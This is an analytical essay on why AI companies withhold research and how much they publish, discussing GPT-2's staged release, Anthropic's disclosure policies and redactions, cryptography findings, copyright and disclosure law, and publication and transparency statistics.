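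Ai2's limited computing power restricted the size and performance of Olmo 3. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, while K3 has 2.8 trillion and uses 104 billion of them at a time. Ai2 said training took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips, which would cost roughly $2.75 million to rent at $2 per chip-hour. That is a large sum for a research institute, but Olmo 3 competed with open models of its own size, not with the best from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its openness also does little to help researchers study problems that appear only in much larger models, or methods that require reinforcement learning on the scale of K3.1 Pro.

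Larger models now come with similar labels. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a family of "open source" models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. That model beat four rival open-weight models on two tests and came second on eight more. It came close to Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model, on one test of using software tools, though Sonnet is not Anthropic's most capable line. Developers use "open source" for anything from just the weights to the full set that Ai2 released, so outsiders can tell little from the label alone about what they can repeat.

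### Do followers publish and leaders withhold?

Sceptics reply to most of these examples that a company publishes when it is behind, because it has little to lose and needs attention, and will stop once it takes the lead. In the formula B − pL, pL is small for a follower because the leader learns little from its paper, while a good paper can quickly make an obscure company famous. If this is right, DeepSeek and Moonshot are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under different owners.

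| Release | Position at the time | What the company published | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's transformer, 2017 | Ahead | The method in full | No |
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Ahead | Scores and a general description | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Behind | Weights and most of the method | Yes |
| Meta's Llama 4, 2025 | Behind | Weights without a full report | Partly |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 2025 | Behind | No weights | No |
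| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Behind | No weights | No |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Close behind | Weights, report and software | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Very close behind | Weights and a launch post | Partly |

The claim fits OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot fairly well. Google's transformer paper is an exception, but the claim's defenders can explain it because Google had no chatbot business to protect in 2017. Alibaba and Baidu are harder for them to explain, because both withheld the weights of a flagship model while they were behind. Meta also became more selective when it was losing ground, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

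A follower competes with other followers as well as with the leader. OpenAI may have learned little from R1, but Alibaba, Moonshot and Baidu learned a great deal, and they compete with DeepSeek for Chinese customers and staff. For a follower, pL can therefore be large even when the leader learns nothing. Baidu and Alibaba also had cloud businesses that could sell access to a closed model, whereas DeepSeek had almost no sales to lose.

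A company that is behind has less to lose by being open, but it still needs a reason to publish. If Moonshot overtakes the American labs, it will have to decide whether to release the weights of a model better than any competitor's and publish a method that no one else has. It released little documentation for K3.1 Pro, which may be an early sign that it will withhold its methods, though the weights are still free to download.

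## Reasons for withholding that do not come from investors

In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a language model similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, and did not release its largest versions, according to a timeline OpenAI published that year. Neither institution had shareholders. The Allen Institute was not habitually secretive, since it later released nearly everything behind Olmo 3. Cases like Grover support a third position in the argument about investors, which is that labs would withhold a lot of research even if nobody expected a return on it.

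People who take this position point to the risk of misuse, attacks on computer systems, lawsuits and the slow pace of academic journals. A company that mainly wants to protect its profits can cite the same reasons, which usually sound better than protecting profits.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In its charter of April 2018, when it was still purely a non-profit with no investors to satisfy, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in the future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. OpenAI has since issued new principles, in 2026, according to index.vn.

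Ten months after the charter, *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced OpenAI's GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs after being trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model because people might use it maliciously. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that OpenAI also withheld the training code and the full dataset. EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

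OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. The February version was 8% of the full size, and the next was about a quarter, MIT Technology Review reported. OpenAI released a version about half the full size in August and the whole model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that they found its writing could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect. OpenAI found no malicious uses of the versions it had released and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model.

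Judging by those five groups, the delay probably stopped few capable developers from getting GPT-2, though it may have stopped less skilled people. By November, other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give others a complete example of a staged release.

KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discusses some critics' accusation that OpenAI withheld the model to generate hype. The timing gives the accusation some support. The Fletcher School recounts that OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and that Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. The subsidiary became public knowledge in March and the investment in July, so OpenAI was probably already planning to raise money when it said GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

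OpenAI published a paper on how GPT-2 worked but withheld the finished model, which is what a spammer would want. A company guarding a technical lead would have done roughly the opposite, because a competitor would rather have the method. Five groups managed to use the method OpenAI published. With GPT-4, OpenAI sold access to the finished model and withheld the method, citing both competition and safety.

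In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a paid online service. It said that the income would support its research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model. Both explanations were reasonable, but from then on, releasing a model's weights would also mean giving away something OpenAI sold, so the company had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to withhold them.

### Anthropic's policy on capability research

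Anthropic's policy of withholding is broader than OpenAI's was with GPT-2, since it covers methods as well as models. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay, the company said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, including work on more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A year later, it told Albergotti that the reason was competition. Both reasons may be true, but quoting only one gives a misleading picture of the company.

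The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made the general case for such a policy in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term, but he worried about the period around the arrival of very advanced AI, when several developers might be racing to finish first.

Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead and needs four months to make its system safe. It can do the safety work and still win. If it has published its methods and its rivals are now only two months behind, it has to skip some safety work or let a less careful developer overtake it. Bostrom concluded that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten the race in this way. He was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals. Anthropic makes nearly the same distinction.

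Bostrom's argument also gives a company a respectable reason to keep its lead, as its shareholders want. The argument justifies secrecy only if the company uses that lead to work on safety, because using it to get further ahead makes the race no safer. Bostrom also recognized that secrecy makes it easier for a small group to monopolize the technology.

A policy like Anthropic's is also hard to apply. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began largely as safety research, and it turned out to make chatbots far more useful. Someone at the company has to decide whether such a method counts as safety or capability research, and outsiders never see the methods classed as capability research.

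### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

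The security reason is unusually strong here. These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so anyone who relies on the affected algorithms has to replace them, whereas a software company can often fix a flaw in its program with an update. The two companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics designed to resist future quantum computers. They expect to finish in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Someone who learned the methods today could attack organizations that had not yet switched.

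In July, Anthropic had published less dangerous findings on the same subject. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. If Anthropic had withheld its more dangerous findings mainly to protect a commercial secret, it would have had good reason to withhold the July attacks too.

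Two direct competitors made the same choice, and neither could keep the discovery from the other because both had already made it.

The companies still gained some commercial benefit. By announcing the discovery, each told customers and shareholders that its unreleased models were extremely capable, much as OpenAI had with GPT-2. The companies also withheld the discovery dates, which would show how strong the models were at a particular time and so are more useful to competitors than to most attackers. But the dates might help a hostile government estimate how soon it could find the same weaknesses, so the companies may have withheld them partly for security.

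Secrecy can't protect anyone for long if other groups can make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They did not say when they would publish. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the vendor has fixed it. That deadline would be too short here, but without any date, outsiders will struggle to tell when the security reason no longer applies.

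### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

A month earlier, Anthropic had withheld information for a reason that is much harder to classify. It had allowed METR, the testing non-profit, to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR data on training methods, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

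METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made public its main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz noted that the missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

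Anthropic's explanation fits both a safety motive and a commercial one. If another developer learns how Anthropic sped up its research, that developer will improve faster. In Bostrom's view this is dangerous because it leaves everyone less time to make advanced AI safe. It could also cost Anthropic's shareholders money, since the company loses part of its lead. The cryptography case is easier to judge because the main victims would be internet users, and an AI company would gain little in the chatbot market from knowing how to break a cipher.

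Anthropic has since given both reasons itself. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, wrote to a committee of the British Parliament on 4 December that the removed information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could also accelerate other developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. She also pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies to "pace the frontier" and supported a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI.

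That record makes the safety reason more believable, though not entirely comfortable, because Anthropic was withholding information that might speed up others while its own progress had roughly doubled in speed.

Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the committee, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said the company could still show it to his committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. This is a good point, because if Anthropic's only worry is that other developers will learn from the material, a confidential reading should concern it much less than publication, although it could still fear a leak.

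The case also includes information that seems too general to help a competitor much. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

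In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The figure of 1.97 in Anthropic's private report would not help a rival build anything. It would have mattered mostly to people trying to judge whether Anthropic was close to its own safety limit. They know about it now, though, because Anthropic let METR read the report and publish what it found.

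### Copyright and disclosure law

Lawyers also have reasons to advise a company to say little, especially about training data. An author who wants to sue an AI company for copyright infringement has to show that the company copied her work. If the company publishes a list of its training data, she can check whether her work is on it. Otherwise, she may have to sue on suspicion and ask a court to make the company hand over its records.

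Disclosing training data can expose a company to lawsuits, as Meta learned in 2023. Its February paper on the first Llama model named the collections of text it had used, including Books3, which contained pirated copies of many thousands of books. That July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta and cited the paper as evidence. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the data only as a new mix from public sources. Meta must have written most of that paper before the lawsuit, so the suit can't explain the change, but it gave anyone at the company who had argued for disclosing less a strong example to cite.

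*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that by spring 2025, nearly 30 lawsuits accused AI developers of copyright infringement. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors. The judge had ruled that training a model on books was lawful but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The company's biggest legal problem was therefore the source of its data, which a detailed report on training data would show.

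The risk of legal claims over training text is a reason to withhold it that doesn't depend on investors, because a university or charity could face the same claims. Shareholders do, however, bear the cost of a company's settlement. Openness is still possible, as the Allen Institute publishes its training text. It may be taking less of a risk than a company would, because it has much less money to lose.

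Companies can also use legal risk to cover a competitive motive. The mix of training data is one of the most valuable things a lab knows, and a company can cite pending litigation as its reason for withholding it without mentioning competitors. But copyright law gives a company no reason to hide its learning algorithm, the way it rewards a model for good reasoning, or the number of chips it used.

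Other laws now require companies to disclose more. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. The official template requires them to name large public datasets and the websites that supplied the most text, but not to list individual works. Companies must also document a model's design and training and give regulators the documentation on request, and the regulators must protect trade secrets. Readers of the public summary therefore learn almost nothing about training methods.

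California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on those risks when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A company may remove trade secrets or anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information, and keep the original for five years.

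Neither law requires a company to publish a training method. A lab could obey both fully and still be as secretive about its algorithms as OpenAI was with GPT-4. The laws may make a lab look more open than it is, because it will publish more pages every year.

### Blog posts instead of peer review

Some papers never reach a journal because AI advances faster than peer review. Researchers usually submit papers to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, in May, hear the decision in September and present in December. *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper eight months after DeepSeek released the model. Moonshot replaced its Kimi K3 with a stronger version after about three months, so a journal article on K3 that took eight months would have described an outdated model.

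A company can put a blog post online the day a result is ready and correct it later. OpenAI updated its original GPT-2 post as it released larger versions of the model. Company researchers also need journals less than academics do, because a university may base promotions on the number of peer-reviewed papers, while a company can judge the work itself. Much of Anthropic's research on how models work internally appears on its own website, with interactive charts that a printed paper could not include.

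This has made company research harder to count. OpenAlex, a large public database of academic work, contained no papers from Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues searched it, so they had to collect the company's research from its website.

Speed explains why a company would skip peer review, but not why it would leave out the method, since it could post a complete preprint as quickly as a blog post. Writing the preprint does take researchers weeks they could spend on the next model. Still, a company that wants to hide something will prefer a format without peer review, such as a blog post, because reviewers can ask for missing details. Peer reviewers got DeepSeek to disclose more about R1.

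### Which safety subjects companies publish on

Strauss and colleagues found very little research on ordinary harms to customers. If companies withheld research mainly because it was dangerous, they should publish this kind fairly freely. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. With the help of an AI model, they identified 1,178 papers about safety or reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they gave each institution a share of it.

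Safety made up 16% of the companies' research and 12% of the universities'. But the companies concentrated on alignment, meaning training models to behave as intended, and on testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medical advice, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers for each company paper |
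|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Strauss and colleagues call companies' secrecy about how people use their products a rational response to "litigation risk and competitive pressure", because detailed records could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. Besides these commercial incentives, they blame researchers' priorities, which have nothing to do with money. Many researchers at these companies worry most about catastrophes that a very capable AI might cause on its own, and they study models in the laboratory because they expect to find the danger there.

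The row on errors complicates the commercial explanation. Mistakes are embarrassing and can lead to lawsuits, yet companies published almost as many papers on them as the universities did, and these papers made up a larger share of the companies' total output. Customers want models that make fewer mistakes, so this research helps to sell the product. Companies seem more willing to publish on a flaw when they have a commercial reason to fix it.

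The numbers are small. Strauss and colleagues also found the subjects by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they will have missed some papers. More importantly, they could count only what the companies published. Eight papers on misinformation could mean that the companies hid others, or that hardly anyone there studied the subject. The dispute over OpenAI's economic research shows that companies may face accusations of hiding research, but most subjects with few papers probably received little study.

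### A disclosure ladder

Because a company can have both a good reason and a convenient one for keeping the same secret, some researchers want companies to put their reasons on record. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposed four levels of disclosure for safety research. The last column shows roughly where some familiar cases would fall.

| Level | What the researchers release | A similar case |
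|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, tests and overall results, with data where the law allows | Olmo 3 |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without dangerous details and with a recorded reason | METR's published assessment |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to approved outsiders | OpenAI's research partners for GPT-2 |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the work and the reason for the delay now, and the material later | The full GPT-2 model |

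The researchers would need approval from a committee with at least one independent member to restrict anything. The committee would have to write down who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether a milder restriction would be enough. It would also choose a level on the ladder and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. A public log would show the kind of material withheld, the review date and who signed. Outsiders could appeal to a new committee.

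Navaie warns that without such a procedure, an exception for dangerous information could become a cover for "selective opacity". He compares the result to drug research, where companies keep their manufacturing processes secret but publish trial plans and side effects.

The cryptography announcement would meet some of these requirements. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that the weaknesses existed, said whom they had told and gave a reason for secrecy, but they did not set a review date or name the people who made the decision. Anthropic's redactions would do worse on the committee's form. The form includes a question about who could misuse the material, and "our competitors would improve faster" answers it only for someone who already accepts Bostrom's argument.

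Navaie wants the ladder to cover trade secrets as well as dangerous information, but his form covers only danger. A company with a purely commercial secret would have to leave the form incomplete or invent a threat. A separate box for commercial reasons would make it easier for the company to answer honestly.

SB 53 already requires companies to describe and justify their redactions, though without an independent committee or a right of appeal. According to Navaie, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't require a committee either, and a company could follow the code fully and still score badly under his scheme. But his scheme is voluntary, and a company that adopted it alone would reveal more than its rivals did. It also applies only to claims about safety. A lab that found a cheaper way to train a model, and made no safety claim about it, could keep the method secret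 without having to justify doing so under the scheme.

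## Whether companies publish fewer papers and less technical detail

For the most part, AI companies now publish less technical detail about their leading models than they used to, but it is much less clear that they publish fewer papers. Their share of the papers at the main AI conferences fell after 2021, while the number of papers they put online has roughly tripled since then. This matters because every explanation for secrecy, including investor pressure, depends on companies publishing less than before.

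### How many papers there are

Researchers published about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities wrote 68.1% of the 2024 papers and companies 11.5%, or about 30,000.

Companies build nearly all the leading models, though. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI picks models that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or have historical importance. Companies built 87 of the 95, universities built one, companies and universities together built five, and other organizations built two. OpenAI had 19 of the models.

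This contrast shows why companies' decisions matter so much. If a company leaves out how it trained a model, other researchers can't expect to learn it from a university that has trained something similar. The contrast doesn't show that companies are hiding anything, because most AI papers, such as studies of how chatbots answer medical questions, don't present a new leading model.

The count of papers has large gaps. Stanford HAI included only English-language work listed in the OpenAlex database, and used software to decide which papers were about AI. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in the same database. The 11.5% figure may therefore be too low, especially for the companies most often accused of secrecy.

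### Companies' share of conference papers

The main AI conferences reject most submissions, so their papers are a more selective sample. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) examined 56,800 papers published from 2014 to 2024 at five of these conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI). The researchers used a Google language model to identify which papers had at least one author who worked for a company. They checked 160 papers by hand and found that the model had classified about 96% of them correctly.

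The share of papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. Coakley and colleagues also say that the number of company papers fell, but their chart shows only the percentage, and a share can fall while the number rises. An invented example shows how:

| | Papers at the conferences | Companies' share | Company papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 6,000 | 30% | 1,800 |
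| Later year | 12,000 | 25% | 3,000 |

Companies lost five percentage points but published 1,200 more papers. Their output would have fallen only if their share had dropped below 15%.

The five conferences published 3,620 papers in 2018, 6,616 in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024. For the number of company papers to fall between 2021 and 2024, companies would have had to lose about 45% of their share of the total, or 70% of it for the number to fall between 2018 and 2024. Companies therefore almost certainly had more papers at these conferences in 2024 than in 2018, and probably more than in 2021.

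A company's share of AI papers can also fall if it publishes as many as before but universities publish more. University output has grown quickly, particularly in China, which now publishes more AI papers than any other country.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar decline by a different method. They searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences for company funding. The share with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

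This decline in acknowledgements of company funding is weaker evidence of withholding than it may look. The acknowledgements probably miss many papers written inside companies, because employees have little reason to thank their employer for their salary. The decline could also mean that companies gave universities fewer grants. Gnewuch and Ruas also left out NeurIPS because their database didn't cover it.

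The number of industry-funded papers may hardly have changed either. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied grew by 18% between 2020 and 2022. If the ten conferences in this study grew at the same rate, the number of industry-funded papers fell by about 3%, which could be due to rounding in the percentages.

Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies were moving to preprints and their own websites, which are quicker and cheaper than conferences. They mention Meta's first Llama model, which Meta described in a preprint. They also suggest that companies were cutting costs at the time, and that the pandemic had made researchers more used to preprints.

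Their data end in 2022, just as ChatGPT came out, so both declines seem to have started before the rush to sell chatbots. Google's publication rules of 2023 and 2025 may have reduced companies' share further, but they came too late to have started that decline.

### Preprints

If companies had mostly been moving from conferences to preprints, their share of preprints should have risen. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, counted papers in the AI category of arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post preprints. They used a language model to sort the papers by where the authors worked. The last two columns of the table below sum Maganur and Kejriwal's figures and leave out papers they could not classify.

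| Year | Company authors only | Company and university authors | All papers with company authors | Share of classified papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 729 | 2,528 | 3,257 | 38% |
| 2022 | 822 | 3,186 | 4,008 | 39% |
| 2023 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 5,842 | 37% |
| 2024 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 8,314 | 36% |
| 2025 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 10,035 | 35% |

The number of papers with company authors tripled in four years, but their share fell by three percentage points. The number written only by company staff grew about as fast as the number with any company author.

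Even the small fall in share may not be real. Maganur and Kejriwal couldn't classify 32% of the papers from 2021 or 37% of those from 2025. They checked 50 of the unclassified papers from each year by hand and found company authors on roughly 30% of the 2021 sample and 38% of the 2025 sample. If the rest of the unclassified papers were similar, companies had a share of about 35% in 2021 and 36% in 2025. Either figure could be off by several points because the samples are small, but there is no sign in them that companies were retreating or making a large move to preprints. Such a move would be hard to see, though, because many conference papers also appear on arXiv.

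Some of the growth in the number of papers may come from labelling. Authors choose their own arXiv categories, and a researcher who works on image recognition may be more likely to add the AI label now than in 2021. The arXiv AI category grew by 51% in 2024, while the broader count in the AI Index grew by 6%. Relabelling would inflate the number of company papers, but it should affect companies' share of papers less, because university researchers have the same reasons to add the label.

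A more serious problem is that "company" covers banks, carmakers, drug firms and small consultancies as well as frontier labs. The five large AI companies that Strauss and colleagues studied published only about 290 papers on generative AI a year, although that count gave them only partial credit for joint papers. If OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped publishing in 2025, the arXiv total of about 10,000 would hardly have changed.

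Joint papers with universities made up nearly three-quarters of the growth in papers with company authors. Some come from students interning at a company or professors working there part-time. Joint papers show that companies take part in published research, but not that they publish the work of their main product teams.

Maganur and Kejriwal also tested whether companies and universities work together as much as they might. They compared the actual share of joint papers with the share they would expect if authors teamed up at random:

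Collaboration index = actual share of joint papers / expected share of joint papers

The index was well below 1 in every major subfield examined. This is weak evidence of secrecy, though, because most people write papers with colleagues they see every day, whatever their employer's rules.

### Startups worth more than a billion dollars

*Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint from July 2026, covers 317 AI unicorns, which are investor-backed private companies valued at more than one billion dollars. Their researchers were lead authors of 2,077 papers, an average of between six and seven per company, but more than half of the companies had none.

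Unicorns are under strong investment pressure, but some may publish little because they have little research to withhold. Many AI startups build products on models they rent from other companies. A startup that uses OpenAI's model to answer customers' emails, for example, may have no training method to hide. Measuring how much unicorns withhold would also require an estimate of how much research they do, perhaps based on the number of scientists they employ.

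The preprint also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where frontier labs now describe much of their work. A detailed report like Moonshot's on Kimi K3 would add nothing to a company's total. The count also excludes Google and other large public companies because they aren't unicorns, so it can't show whether startups publish less than those companies. The figures support the claim that most AI unicorns contribute little to the scientific literature, but they don't reliably measure how much these companies disclose.

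### Technical detail about the leading models

These counts don't measure whether companies explain how their best models work. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the Stanford scorecard that ranked IBM first, comes closer to measuring this. It gives companies one point for each of 100 indicators they meet, such as disclosing a model's size or the sources of its data.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Changes in the scorecard explain much of both the rise and the fall, so the scores are weak evidence that companies became much more open and then much more secretive.

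The 2023 index used information that companies had already published. The 2024 index used reports requested from the companies, in which the average company disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Most of the 21-point rise therefore came from information that companies disclosed on request. The companies did become more open, but partly because they were about to be scored.

In 2025, the researchers revised the indicators and added new ones, including some on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged about 22 points. Several companies and projects left, including BigCode, an open research project that had scored 85.

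Only nine companies appeared in both 2024 and 2025:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |

The average for these nine companies fell six points, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, while the average for all companies fell by about 17 before rounding. Roughly two-thirds of the larger drop therefore came from scoring a different set of companies each year, and some of the rest probably came from the new indicators.

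The falls at Meta, Mistral and OpenAI are still too large to dismiss. Meta lost almost half its points and Mistral lost two-thirds. All the companies were scored on the same indicators in 2025, and IBM and Writer improved. Meta probably lost many points because it decided not to publish a technical report on Llama 4. OpenAI's 14-point fall is harder to interpret, since it's only moderately larger than the fall at AI21 Labs, which remained one of the most open companies.

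IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM doesn't compete to build the best general-purpose model, and many of its customers are large organizations that want to know what is in the software they buy. It therefore has more to gain and less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI does.

The index measures secrecy about methods imprecisely because every indicator counts equally. A company could gain points by explaining its acceptable use policies while revealing nothing new about training. But training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about in 2025, and researchers need details of both to reproduce a result.

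Stanford HAI reports that 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 came without their training code, and only four came with code that anyone could freely use. The two groups were about the same size in 2020, but by 2023 most notable models came without training code.

Part of this shift arises because university researchers, who usually have more reason to release code, now build almost none of the models on the list. Withholding code also doesn't always keep a method secret. DeepSeek withheld the training code for R1 but explained the algorithm well enough for others to use it. The figure of 80 therefore overstates how many methods are secret, though it shows how rarely outsiders can repeat a company's work exactly.

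OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing basic facts about several of their largest models, including parameter count, training data size and training time. This distorts the field's statistics. The largest reported models have had around a trillion parameters for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks that models probably kept growing and that the companies with the largest ones stopped reporting their size.

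Outsiders can still estimate how much computing power a company used to train a model. Epoch AI usually works it out from the number and type of chips, or from the size of the model and its training data. When a company discloses none of this, Epoch AI may estimate it from the model's test scores. Researchers can't use that estimate to study how computing power affects test scores, because it was derived from those scores.

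Smaller developers have meanwhile been sharing more. Uploads of models to Hugging Face, the main website for open models, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, and uploads of datasets quadrupled. Many of these models are probably modified versions of existing ones, so the growth in uploads overstates how much they add to knowledge of how to train a leading model.

### Why published papers share more code

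Coakley and colleagues' findings seem to contradict the figures on training code. They found that the share of experimental papers with shared code at the five conferences they studied rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The share that provided code and also used public data rose from 11% to 64%.

They estimated from this how many papers other researchers could reproduce. An earlier team had managed to reproduce six of seven papers that shared both code and data, or 86%, and five of 15 that shared only data, or 33%. Coakley and colleagues applied those rates to each year's papers:

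Reproducible share = 0.86 × share with code and data + 0.33 × share with data only

In 2024, 64% of the papers had both code and data and another 27% had only data, which gives an estimate of 64%. The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. The rates come from only 22 papers, so the estimate is very rough, as Coakley and colleagues acknowledge. The increase in code sharing is much better established, but they counted any paper that linked to code, without checking whether the link worked or the code was complete.

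The two sets of figures describe different things, which explains most of the apparent contradiction. Universities write most conference papers, many of which describe experiments that a small team can run. Companies build most notable models, and hundreds of engineers may have spent years on the training code. University researchers can therefore post their experiments online while companies such as OpenAI withhold their code.

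Companies may also be choosing to publish papers that no longer give them an edge. This would make their published work look more open even as they withheld more. Suppose that a company finishes 100 papers a year. Sixty would be of little use to rivals, and the authors share code for 50 of those. The other 40 contain valuable methods, and the authors share code for only four. The company then stops publishing the valuable papers:

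| | Papers published | Papers with code | Share with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 54 | 54% |
| After | 60 | 50 | 83% |

The company published fewer papers and less code, and withheld what its rivals most wanted, though someone who read only the published papers would think it had become much more open.

Coakley and colleagues tracked seven kinds of information in papers, including code, public data, computer hardware and the set-up of the experiment. University papers more often led on these measures before 2018, but company papers have more often led since then. They connect this change to the decline in companies' share of papers. They argue that the companies that still publish at conferences may be sharing material with no remaining competitive value, or publishing mainly for their reputation.

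The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. Company papers became better documented in 2018, when companies' share was around its peak and before it declined. A company could still have replaced sensitive papers with harmless ones without publishing fewer overall, but the study has no evidence of this. Over the whole period, company papers led in 200 comparisons and university papers in 177, a difference small enough that chance could explain it.

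The comparisons of code sharing alone fit the idea of competitive caution better. In 2021, company papers were more likely than university papers to share code at NeurIPS and ICLR. From 2022 to 2024, university papers led at nearly all five conferences. Company papers did better on other measures, such as using public data. This is roughly what we would expect if companies were willing to describe their experiments but reluctant to release their code. However, Coakley and colleagues recorded only which group led each year, so the gaps may have been small.

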